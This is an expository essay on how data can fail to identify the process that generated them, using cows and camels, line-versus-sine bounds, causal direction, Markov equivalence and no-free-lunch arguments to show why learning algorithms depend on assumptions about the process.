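# When data cannot tell which process generated them, and how assumptions about the process decide which learning algorithm to use

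## Data, generating processes and learning algorithms

The most common form of machine learning uses examples with known answers to produce a rule for answering new cases. For example, a�collection of labelled photographs might show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape would label every photograph correctly, and so would a rule based on the background. The two rules would give different answers for a cow on sand, but the collection contains no such photograph.

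*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example in this pure form and notes that the label of a single cow in the desert would resolve the ambiguity. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly looser version, in which most of the cow pictures happen to be taken in green pastures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) includes actual pictures of cows outside pastures, against a beach, waves and a boat.

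The difficulty in the cow example is a much more general one. More than one process could have produced the same data, and those processes can produce different outcomes in cases nobody has seen yet, but a learning algorithm still has to return a rule.

### The process behind the photographs

The data-generating process is the mechanism that produces the observations, including its causes and chance elements. For the photographs, it covers where the animals live, where photographers go, which pictures people kept, and how the names were assigned.

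How the names got attached matters more than it might seem. Suppose a person looked at each animal and typed its name. Now suppose instead that nobody looked, and a script checked the colour of the ground and filled in "cow" for green and "camel" for beige. Both processes yield exactly the same collection. Given a new picture of a cow on sand, the person would type "cow" and the script would fill in "camel". So the shape rule is right if the person did the labelling and the background rule is right if the script did. (Most people's confidence that shape is the correct answer comes from what they know about how photographs get their names, which is knowledge about the process. It isn't in the pictures.)

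The photograph is the input, $X$, and the name is the label, $Y$. The collection is a sample, a finite list of pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of photograph and name. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that the joint distribution is a theoretical construct, and that in practice people have only the sample. The usual assumption connecting the two is that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same joint distribution.

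Prediction needs the conditional distribution, the probability of each label given the input:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X,Y)}{P(X)}.$$

If each photograph is reduced to two features, shape and ground, and half the photographs show cows, all on grass, then the probability of "cow" given a cow shape on grass is 0.5/0.5, which is 1. The probability of "cow" given a cow shape on sand is 0/0, which is undefined. Knowing the joint distribution perfectly, say from an unlimited supply of photographs from the same source, would still not give an answer for the cow on sand, because none of those photographs would show one.

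### Fitting a rule and testing it

The standard recipe for picking a rule is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Start with a loss, which for naming animals can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a rule $f$ is its expected loss over the whole joint distribution, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(f(X),Y)]$. Nobody can compute that without knowing the distribution, so ERM uses the average loss on the sample as a stand-in, and chooses from some class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules the one that makes it smallest:

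$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}(f(x_i),y_i).$$

On the cow and camel photographs, the shape rule and the background rule both have zero empirical risk, so ERM as a criterion does not favour either. A program that implements ERM still returns a rule, and whatever makes it favour one rule over others that fit equally well is called inductive bias.

The usual safeguard is held-out testing, which means setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring the rule's error on it afterwards. This is a good way to catch a rule that has memorised its training examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for held-out testing to work: the test data must be independent of the rules under test, so they can't have been used in training; they must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must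 be enough of them. If these conditions hold, the measured error is a fair estimate of the risk, which is the expected error on further draws from that distribution.

None of this helps choose between the two rules in the cow and camel example, because a random split puts cows on grass and camels on sand into both parts. Both rules therefore make no errors on the held-out part, just as they made none in training.

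The point also holds for imperfect rules. Suppose each of two rules errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. Wherever they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so they can differ on at most $2\varepsilon$ of it. If each has an error of 1%, they can differ on at most 2% of pictures. Lee and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell such near-optimal rules apart by their predictions on data from the source distribution, including held-out data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same argument with drawings of stars and moons, where an object's shape, its area in white pixels and its position on the page each indicate the category. They write that it is "impossible to distinguish" between the three as long as the test drawings come from the same source as the training drawings.

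Real collections nearly always contain a few exceptions, such as cows on sand, and these can help a held-out test separate the two rules. If 5% of the animals stand on the wrong ground, the background rule errs on 5% of the pictures, so a test on a thousand of them should turn up about fifty mistakes, while a flawless shape rule would make none. But suppose the animals are often far away or half hidden, and the best available shape rule errs on 10%. The background rule then scores better, and it is more accurate as long as the pictures keep coming from the same source. The concern about the background rule is its error on pictures from a different distribution, which the held-out test doesn't measure.

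### When the source changes

An environment is a setting whose data share a single distribution, such as one country, one hospital or one year. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "a state of the data-generating process", which can be thought of as the same process with some of its settings changed. Formally, as in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution of $(X^e,Y^e)$ and supplies its own i.i.d. sample. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Data from a distribution other than the training one are out of distribution, like the cow on sand for a model trained on the opening collection.

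Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, define the cows and camels problem as an explicit process with three environments, here called A, B and C. Each "photograph" is ten numbers, five for the animal and five for the background, with the animal's numbers scaled down to a hundredth so that the background is the stronger signal. Across A, B and C, the share of cows is 30%, 50% and 70%, and the chance that an animal stands on its usual ground is 95%, 97% and 99%. Multiplying these probabilities gives the following mix of pictures.

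| Environment | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on sand | Camel on grass | P(cow given grass) | P(cow given cow shape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.5% | 1.5% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 0.89 | 1 |
| B | 48.5% | 1.5% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 0.97 | 1 |
| C | 69.3% | 0.7% | 29.7% | 0.3% | 0.996 | 1 |

Grass is strong evidence of a cow in all three environments, but its strength varies among them. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label can change. Shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every environment considered. The background rule errs whenever an animal stands on the wrong ground, so its error rate is 1% to 5% in these environments. It would be 95% in a fourth environment where 95% of the animals stood on the wrong ground.

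ERM in its ordinary form pools the data. If A, B and C are mixed in equal parts, the probability of a cow given grass is 0.965, which matches none of the three, and you can no longer tell from the pooled data that the probability varied. Arjovsky and colleagues object to this pooling. Their example is the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version shuffles the writers together so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes. Arjovsky and colleagues call shuffling "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". It makes the i.i.d. assumption more nearly true, but it discards the information about what was stable from one writer to the next.

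The two dials produce different kinds of shift. Changing only the share of cows produces label shift, in which the frequency of labels changes but the distribution of inputs given the label does not. Changing only the chance of usual ground produces covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the whole input stays the same. This holds only for the whole input, because the probability of a cow given the ground alone does change.

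### Observing a background and setting one

Hardt and Recht suggest thinking of a causal model as a computer program that generates data from random noise, one instruction at a time. Environment A is then a program of four lines:

1. animal := cow with probability 0.3, otherwise camel
2. ground := the animal's usual ground with probability 0.95, otherwise the other ground
3. photograph := a picture of that animal on that ground
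4. label := the animal's name

A causal graph is a diagram of such a program, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Butler and colleagues say an arrow means that forcing the cause to different values should affect how likely the effect is, with all other factors constant. Here arrows run from animal to ground, from animal to label, and from both animal and ground to photograph, but none runs from ground to label.

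There are two ways to get pictures with grass from the program. The first is to select the pictures that show grass from its output, and 89% of those show cows. The second is to change line 2 to "ground := grass" and run the program again. Every animal then stands on grass, and 30% of them are cows, because the ground doesn't influence which animal appears. In symbols, $P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass})=0.89$ while $P(\text{cow}\mid do(\text{grass}))=0.3$. The $do$ marks an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal processes alone. On the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows into that variable. A randomised drug trial is meant to do the same by using a coin toss, rather than a patient's education or insurance, to determine who takes the drug.

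Observing a variable's value and setting the variable to that value can give different probabilities for an outcome, depending on the causal graph. In a toy population from Hardt and Recht, exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease, and weight has no effect on the heart. Among people observed to be overweight, one in three has heart disease, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. Rewriting the program that generates the population so that everyone is overweight gives a rate of one in six, the same as in the original population. When Hardt and Recht change the population so that weight affects exercise, observing and setting both give one in six.

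Image editing makes it possible to actually change the background of a photograph. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a procedure that cuts out the foreground, fills in the hole behind it, and recombines foregrounds and backgrounds at random before training. This produces the pictures of cows on sand that the collection lacked. But the new pictures keep the labels of their foregrounds, so the procedure assumes that the animal determines the label. If the script that detects green and beige had assigned the original labels, swapping backgrounds would destroy the only signal that determined them.

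*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) models a distribution shift as an intervention. Going from environment A to environment B changes lines 1 and 2 and leaves lines 3 and 4 as they were. Knowing which lines are likely to change helps predict which rules will keep working.

Butler and colleagues describe an invented hospital case in which that knowledge is missing. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works well at the hospital where its developers built it but badly at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so the investigators try importance weighting, which counts some training patients more heavily so that the training mix resembles the new one. It barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings, and the right fix was to calibrate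 the measurements. The inputs would also have had a different distribution if the second hospital had merely had older patients, but then reweighting would have been sensible to try.

The percentages for environment A are also consistent with more than one set of causal arrows. In the four-line program, the animal is a cause of the ground. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) lists two other ways a feature like the background can become associated with a label, and either could produce the same percentages. One is a common cause, such as a climate that determines both which animals people keep and what grows underfoot. The other is selection, as when an editor throws out most of the atypical pictures.

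The first question is when even unlimited data of a given kind are not enough to identify the process that produced them. The second is what should decide which learning algorithm to use in those cases.

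## When two processes produce the same data

Two processes are observationally equivalent when they give the observable data the same probability distribution, so no amount of that data can favour one over the other. Data can also fail to separate two processes for more ordinary reasons, which have different remedies. If the readings are too few or too noisy, more of them will help. If they all come from a narrow range of inputs, the remedy is to take readings outside that range. If the processes are observationally equivalent, telling them apart requires either a different kind of data, such as data from an experiment, or an assumption that the data can't supply.

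Overfitting is a separate problem. A rule overfits when it follows the noise in its training examples, like a wiggly curve that passes through all ten noisy readings. Testing the rule on held-out data reveals this. A small sample makes overfitting more likely, but two sensible curves can also fit a small sample equally well without either following the noise. When the range is narrow or the processes are equivalent, both rules can pass the held-out test, as the shape and background rules did in the cows and camels example, where the range was narrow.

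A quantity is identifiable under stated assumptions if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. This means that any two processes that satisfy the assumptions and give the data the same distribution must have the same value of that quantity. Some quantities of a process can be identifiable while others aren't.

### A straight line or a sine curve

The candidate processes $y=x$ and $y=\sin x$ produce nearly the same data when all the inputs lie between 0 and 0.39. The gap between the curves is roughly $x^3/6$, so it is largest at $x=0.39$, where it is 0.0098. Physics students rely on this when they treat the force on a gently swinging pendulum as proportional to its angle (0.39 radians is about 22 degrees). At $x=3.14$, with the pendulum almost upside down, the line predicts 3.14 and the sine predicts about 0.

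How well could anyone tell these two apart from readings in the narrow range? Suppose each reading is the true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$, and let $e$ be the largest gap between the curves. A selection rule is any procedure that takes $n$ readings and names a curve. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the distributions of the whole set of $n$ readings under the line and the sine, and $A$ for the collection of datasets on which the rule names the line. If each curve is equally likely to be the true one, the rule's average error is

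$$\tfrac12\big[(1-P_1(A)) + P_2(A)\big] = \tfrac12\big[1-(P_1(A)-P_2(A))\big].$$

The difference $P_1(A)-P_2(A)$ can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_1$ and $P_2$ give to any single event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts a ceiling on that distance: it is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For two normal distributions with the same spread and means $e$ apart, $K$ is $e^2/(2s^2)$. Independent readings add up, so $n$ of them give at most $ne^2/(2s^2)$, and the total variation distance is at most $e\sqrt n/(2s)$. Therefore

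$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(1-\frac{e\sqrt n}{2s}\right).$$

With $e=0.01$, $s=0.1$ and $n=100$, every selection rule errs at least 25% of the time. At $n=400$ the bound reaches zero.

Pinsker's inequality is loose here, so a bound of zero doesn't mean that 400 readings are enough. The best possible rule picks the curve with the smaller sum of squared errors, as ERM does with squared loss. If the gap were exactly $e$ at every reading, this rule would err with probability $\Phi(-e\sqrt n/(2s))$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This formula underestimates the error probability for the line and the sine, because their gap is close to 0.01 only near the edge. With readings spread evenly over the range, the root-mean-square gap is about 0.0037.

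| Readings | Bound from Pinsker's inequality | Best rule, gap of 0.01 everywhere | Best rule, readings spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 40% | 46% |
| 100 | 25% | 31% | 43% |
| 400 | 0% | 16% | 36% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 2% | 23% |

Getting the error down to 1% would take about 16,000 evenly spread readings. A single reading at $x=1$, where the gap is 0.16, gives an error of about 21%, which is lower than the error from 1,600 readings inside the range. A single reading at $x=2$ leaves almost no chance of error.

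So the narrow range weakens the data for this pair but doesn't make them useless. But a third curve, which follows $y=x$ up to 0.39 and stays flat afterwards, agrees exactly with the line on the whole range. Any rule for choosing between those two therefore has an error of 50%, however many readings there are and however little noise they contain.

### A limit on every selection rule

Aguilar, Nagler and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a general version of this bound as their Proposition 1. They assume that the $n$ inputs are independent draws from one distribution on a window $W$, and that each label is the value of one of two processes plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The root-mean-square gap between the processes over the training inputs is at most $\varepsilon$. For any test that uses only these data, the probability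 of naming the right process, in whichever of the two cases it does worse, is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The proof first holds the inputs fixed, which reduces the problem to telling apart two normal distributions with known means. The exact success rate of the best test is known for that case, and the proof then averages over the random inputs. The paper also derives a looser bound from Pinsker's inequality. With 200 readings, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071, the looser bound allows a success rate of up to 100%, while the sharper one allows up to 84%.

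The proposition also covers cross-validation, because the resulting choice is a function of the same $n$ readings. Cross-validation divides the training data into, say, five parts, fits each candidate on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring. This can use the readings more carefully, but it can't produce a reading from outside the window.

The proposition needs only two candidate curves, which can both be smooth and simple, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible labellings. But it restricts a test only while $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ is not much larger than $\sigma$, and beyond that point the ceiling is close to 100%. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on simple curves, including the one on cross-validation, lie beyond it. Those experiments therefore don't test the bound, but they examine a related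 difficulty, that a learner choosing from a large class of curves can fit a window very well and still be wrong outside it.

In the simplest experiment, the true curve is $\sin x$, and the training data are noiseless values for inputs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The alternative is the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of $x$ that approximates the sine near zero. The two curves differ by at most 1.1% on the training interval, but at $3\pi$ the polynomial is about 800 and the sine is 0. A neural network that receives $x$ as its input has an error of 0.3% on the training interval and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. If the same network receives $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead, its error is 0.3% in both places, because those inputs repeat and every new $x$ gives a pair of values similar to ones in training. If the polynomial were the true curve, predictions from those inputs would be off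 by 99.8%. Choosing these inputs assumes that the process is periodic, and it improves predictions outside the training interval only if that assumption is correct.

The assumption can also be built into a pretrained model. Aguilar and colleagues gave the polynomial's values in the window to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series. The model continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the values.

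Another experiment pairs $x^2$ with the exponential curve $4^{x-1}$. They are equal at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and within about 11% of each other in between, but at $x=10$ the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. A person with 150 noisy readings between 1 and 2 might fit a straight line to $\log y$ against $\log x$, which assumes a power law, or to $\log y$ against $x$, which assumes an exponential. When the data came from $x^2$, the power-law fit had an error of 3.2% on inputs from 2 to 10, and the exponential fit had an error above 9,999%. When the data came from the exponential, the errors were 99.8% for the power-law fit and 12.8% for the exponential fit. In this case, the readings between 1 and 2 gave some reason to prefer the correct fit, which had an error of about 1% there, compared with about 3% for the wrong one. But a person could not tell from that difference how large the wrong fit's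 error would be beyond 2.

For the cross-validation experiment, the true curve was again a sine, with 200 slightly noisy readings between $-\pi$ and 0. The candidates were a fit on $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Five-fold cross-validation picked the sine and cosine fit in 244 of 300 trials (81%) and one of the polynomials in the rest. Scoring the candidates on 100 readings between 0 and $\pi$ picked the sine and cosine fit in all 300 trials. The second method had an advantage because it used labels from outside the training window, and in this version the extra strip was as wide as the window itself. With a strip about 1% as wide as the window, it did worse than cross-validation, and the narrowest strip tested that did better was 5% as wide. Still, if you can collect readings just past the edge of the data, they can be very useful for choosing between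 candidates.

Aguilar and colleagues found similar results on real measurements. They trained on 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A linear fit on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass, which matches the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A neural network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 79%. Giving the network the logarithms reduced the error only to 61%, so the right inputs were not enough without a model that extrapolates linearly. A nearly correct assumption can also fail. In a synthetic periodic task, inputs with a frequency 10% too low fitted the training range about as well as inputs with the exact frequency, but their error outside that range was roughly thirty times higher.

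### A correlation with no direction

Now suppose there is no shortage and no narrow range. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and let someone have unlimited readings of both. (If it helps, $X$ is how much a person exercises and $Y$ is their mood, both in standard units.) One program that generates such data draws $X$ first and then sets

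$$Y := 0.8X + E,$$

where $E$ is independent normal noise with variance 0.36. The variance of $Y$ is then $0.64+0.36=1$. Another program draws $Y$ first and sets $X := 0.8Y + E'$, with noise of the same size. Both programs give means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and for jointly normal variables those numbers determine the entire distribution. The programs are observationally equivalent. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, give formulas that reverse any linear process with normal noise in this way.

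Among cases where $X$ happens to be 2, the mean of $Y$ is 1.6 under either program. The programs differ when we set $X$ to 2. The first program computes $Y$ from the new value of $X$, so the mean of $Y$ becomes 1.6. The second computes $Y$ before $X$, so the mean of $Y$ stays at 0. Getting people to exercise therefore improves their mood if the first program is right, but has no effect on it if the second is.

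A hidden standard normal variable $Z$ that affects $X$ and $Y$ equally can also produce a correlation of 0.8 with the right strengths, even if neither $X$ nor $Y$ affects the other. Now suppose $X := 0.96Z + \text{noise}$ and $Y := 1.875Z - X + \text{noise}$, with the noise variances chosen to keep both variables at variance 1. The correlation is again $1.875\times0.96-1=0.8$, even though $X$ lowers $Y$.

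| Process | Mean of Y where X is observed to be 2 | Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | Mean of X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden common cause only | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause, and X lowers Y | 1.6 | −2 | 0 |

The correlation is identifiable, and so is the best prediction of $Y$ from an observed $X$, which is $0.8X$ in every row. Someone who only wants to predict $Y$ in new pairs from the same source doesn't need to know which row is true. The effect of setting $X$ isn't identifiable, and without further assumptions the data don't determine even its sign.

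Mooij and colleagues show that any joint density that is positive everywhere, not only a normal one, can come from a process in either direction. For each case, let $E$ be the percentile of its $Y$ among all cases with the same $X$. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever $X$ is, so $E$ is independent of $X$ and can serve as the noise. $X$ and $E$ together determine $Y$, so "draw $X$, draw $E$, look up $Y$" is a process in which $X$ causes $Y$, and it reproduces the data exactly. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ in this construction gives a process in which $Y$ causes $X$.

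Two processes with opposite causal directions can produce the same data because the rule that determines the effect from the cause and the noise can be arbitrarily complicated. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of noise that acts as a switch, selecting for each case one of several completely different functions from cause to effect. If the rule can be this complicated, the causal direction can't be inferred from the two variables alone.

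### Three variables and a common effect

A third variable can help, because it allows a check for conditional independence. $X$ and $Z$ are conditionally independent given $Y$ if, among cases with the same $Y$, knowing $X$ says nothing more about $Z$. Consider three graphs:

- $X \to Y \to Z$, a chain
- $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$, the same chain reversed
- $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$, a common cause

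In the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, the reversed chain $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ and the common-cause graph $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$, $X$ and $Z$ are related but become independent given $Y$. If the variables are standard normal and every arrow has a coefficient of 0.8, all three graphs give a correlation of 0.8 between $X$ and $Y$, 0.8 between $Y$ and $Z$, and 0.64 between $X$ and $Z$, and hence the same joint distribution. An experiment that sets $Y$ to 2 would tell them apart, because it moves the mean of $Z$ to 1.6 in the chain, the mean of $X$ to 1.6 in the reversed chain, and both means to 1.6 in the common-cause graph.

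In the common effect, $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$, by contrast, $X$ and $Z$ are independent but become related once $Y$ is held fixed. Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with a car that won't start, where the two possible causes are an empty battery and a broken starter. If each fault independently occurs in 10% of cars and either one stops the car from starting, then across all cars the state of the battery gives no information about the starter. But among cars that won't start, the starter is broken in 10% of those with an empty battery and in 100% of those with a good one, because it is the only other possible cause. Unlimited data on all three variables would therefore distinguish the common effect from the other graphs.

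Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. In 1990 Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs without loops are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same v-structures. *Learning Linear Polytree Structural Equation Models* (2021) defines a v-structure as a common effect of two variables that have no arrow between them. A proof in *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) helps explain the result by moving between equivalent graphs one arrow flip at a time. Flipping an arrow preserves equivalence when the two variables it connects have the same other causes. In the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, neither $X$ nor $Y$ has any other cause, so the first arrow can flip, which produces the common-cause graph. In the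 common effect, $Y$ has the extra cause $Z$ and $X$ doesn't, so the arrow from $X$ can't flip, and the same reasoning applies to the arrow from $Z$.

Algorithms that use conditional independence return a Markov equivalence class and orient only the edges that point the same way in every graph in the class. Even this partial result depends on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. Without faithfulness, two real influences could cancel exactly and look like no influence. With only two related variables, these algorithms cannot find the direction, because neither $X \to Y$ nor $Y \to X$ implies any independence.

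### Underdetermination in philosophy

Philosophers of science have a related but broader idea, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example very close to the exercise and mood case. A high correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground doesn't determine whether the games cause the aggression, because a third factor such as bullying could be responsible. A draft of the same entry, *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, uses the name "contrastive underdetermination" for the general suggestion that whatever evidence supports a theory may support some rival theory about as well. (Holist underdetermination is a different matter, about which of several hypotheses to blame when a prediction fails.)

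Having too few readings or too narrow a range is only a temporary version of this problem, since more or wider-ranging data would resolve it. Observational equivalence is closer, but it holds only for a particular kind of data. Passive observation can't separate the first two rows of the table above, but one experiment that sets $X$ can. The strong form of the philosophical thesis covers all evidence, including experiments. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, objects that it is "little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction." Even if he is right, his objection doesn't apply to the normal pair, because its equivalence follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on any account of induction.

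### Breaking the tie with an assumption

*On the Construction of the Inclusion Boundary Neighbourhood for Markov Equivalence Classes* (2013) notes that graphs that can produce the same distributions have the same conditional independences, but that the converse doesn't hold in general. So if an assumption limits the kinds of process allowed, two Markov equivalent graphs may no longer be able to produce the same data, in which case the direction of the edges on which they differ becomes identifiable.

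The additive noise model is the best-known assumption of this sort. It requires that

$$Y = f(X) + E, \qquad E \text{ independent of } X.$$

The effect may depend on the cause through any function $f$, but the scatter around that function must be the same for every value of the cause. This rules out the switch in Schölkopf and colleagues' example.

For a case where the assumption works, let $X$ and $E$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $Y = X + E$. Given any $X$, the possible values of $Y$ fill an interval of length 1. But if $Y$ is 0.2, $X$ must be between 0 and 0.2, while if $Y$ is 1, $X$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The spread of $X$ depends on $Y$, so no additive noise model runs from $Y$ to $X$. If we assume that one of the two directions has additive noise, $X$ must be the cause. A correlation wouldn't reveal this, because the mean of $X$ given $Y$ is exactly $Y/2$,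 a straight line, and the residuals around it are uncorrelated with $Y$, though their spread depends on it.

That also explains why the normal pair is an exception. Fitting $X$ on $Y$ leaves the residual $X-0.8Y$, which is uncorrelated with $Y$. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so an additive noise model exists in both directions. Zhang and Hyvärinen proved that under some smoothness conditions all such exceptions belong to five classes. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) lists these classes, starting with the linear normal case. Either a nonlinear $f$ or noise that isn't normal is usually enough to identify the direction. A function that takes the same value twice, such as $X^2$, is always enough under the same conditions.

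Even in the linear normal case, we can identify the direction by assuming that the noise terms of both variables have equal variance, because the effect then has a larger variance than the cause. But this assumption depends on the units, since measuring $Y$ in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. It would also rule out both directions for the pair above, where the noise variances are 1 and 0.36.

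Identifiability means that unlimited data would reveal the process, but in a finite sample noise can still hide it. In simulations of linear models, *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (2021) reports that the method never found the direction reliably when both the cause and the noise were normal, as the theory predicts. With other distributions, it worked better when the noise had a smaller range than the cause. When the noise had more than fifty times the range of the cause, most versions of the method were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

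A more serious objection is that additive noise is hard to check. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls it "a very substantive assumption" given all the possible relations between a cause and an effect. The assumption is natural when the scatter comes from a measuring instrument, but much less so when the noise multiplies the effect or changes how the cause works. It also depends on the scale. If $Y = XE$ and all values are positive, the noise is additive for $\log Y$ but not for $Y$.

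The obvious test for additive noise is to fit a curve and check whether the residuals are independent of the input. Mooij and colleagues point out that the fitted curve is never exactly right, and its errors can make the residuals depend on the input even when the true noise doesn't. They knew of no threshold that would make the test reliable. They instead assume that exactly one direction has additive noise, and choose the direction whose residuals look more independent. This method gives an answer for almost any dataset, including those where the assumption is false.

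If both directions fit badly, the noise may not be additive or there may be a hidden common cause. Schölkopf and colleagues say the method can't find the direction in those cases. A good fit in one direction isn't proof, because $Y$ could still be the cause if its distribution happened to match the mechanism. Mooij and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely, but they present this as an empirical assumption.

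The researchers tested whether methods could find the causal direction in 100 real pairs of variables, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods, based on additive noise, was right in 63% of cases, give or take 10 points, and they say they would need more pairs to reach statistical significance. This old result is weak support on its own, since guessing would get 50%. To score the methods, they needed to know the right answers, which they worked out from what the variables stand for. For example, altitude affects temperature, but heating a weather station doesn't change its altitude.

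## Why data alone cannot choose the learning algorithm

Mooij and colleagues could name the cause in a pair of variables only after assuming that one direction has additive noise. There is a general argument that every learning algorithm is in the same position. It goes roughly like this:

1. The training data don't fix the labels of inputs outside them.
2. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling those inputs, every algorithm does equally well on them.
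3. So preferring one algorithm to another means assuming that the process makes some of those labellings likelier than others.

The claim about averages is the contested one. The conclusion survives without it, though in a weaker form than people sometimes give it.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use an example small enough to write out in full. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. These three features completely determine whether a bowl is tasty. Someone has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. The other two can be labeled tasty or not tasty in four ways, and the table shows how often three learners would be wrong about them.

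| True labels of the two untried kinds | Predicts "not tasty" for both | Predicts "tasty" for both | Predicts "not tasty", then "tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Not tasty, tasty | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Tasty, not tasty | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Tasty, tasty | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any procedure that works from the six known labels gives one of four answers for the two untried kinds. Each answer is completely right under one labelling of those two kinds, half right under two and completely wrong under one. This also holds for a procedure that first chooses the learner by cross-validation.

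*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ inputs seen, $k^{n-m}$ complete labellings fit the data. At any unseen input, each label occurs in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them. For the oatmeal, $2^2=4$ labellings fit the data, and each of the two untried kinds is "tasty" in two of them.

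The average of 50% applies only to inputs outside the training data, so algorithms can still differ on inputs they have already seen. If all eight kinds of bowl turn up equally often, a learner that reproduces the six known labels errs on 12.5% of bowls on average, and one that does not can do much worse.

### From Hume to Wolpert

This mathematical argument is related to one by David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what reason we have to expect new cases to resemble old ones. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reconstruction of Hume's argument, logic can't justify the expectation, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. Experience can't justify it either, because the expectation's past success is a reason to trust it tomorrow only if new cases resemble old ones, which is what we are trying to justify.

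In 1946 Nelson Goodman added a difficulty that remains even if the future will resemble the past. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a modern version in which "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Extending the green pattern predicts green emeralds in 2031, while extending the grue pattern predicts blue ones. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition contains an arbitrary date, but Goodman imagined people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) as their basic colour words. To them, "green" is the contrived word, since it means grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

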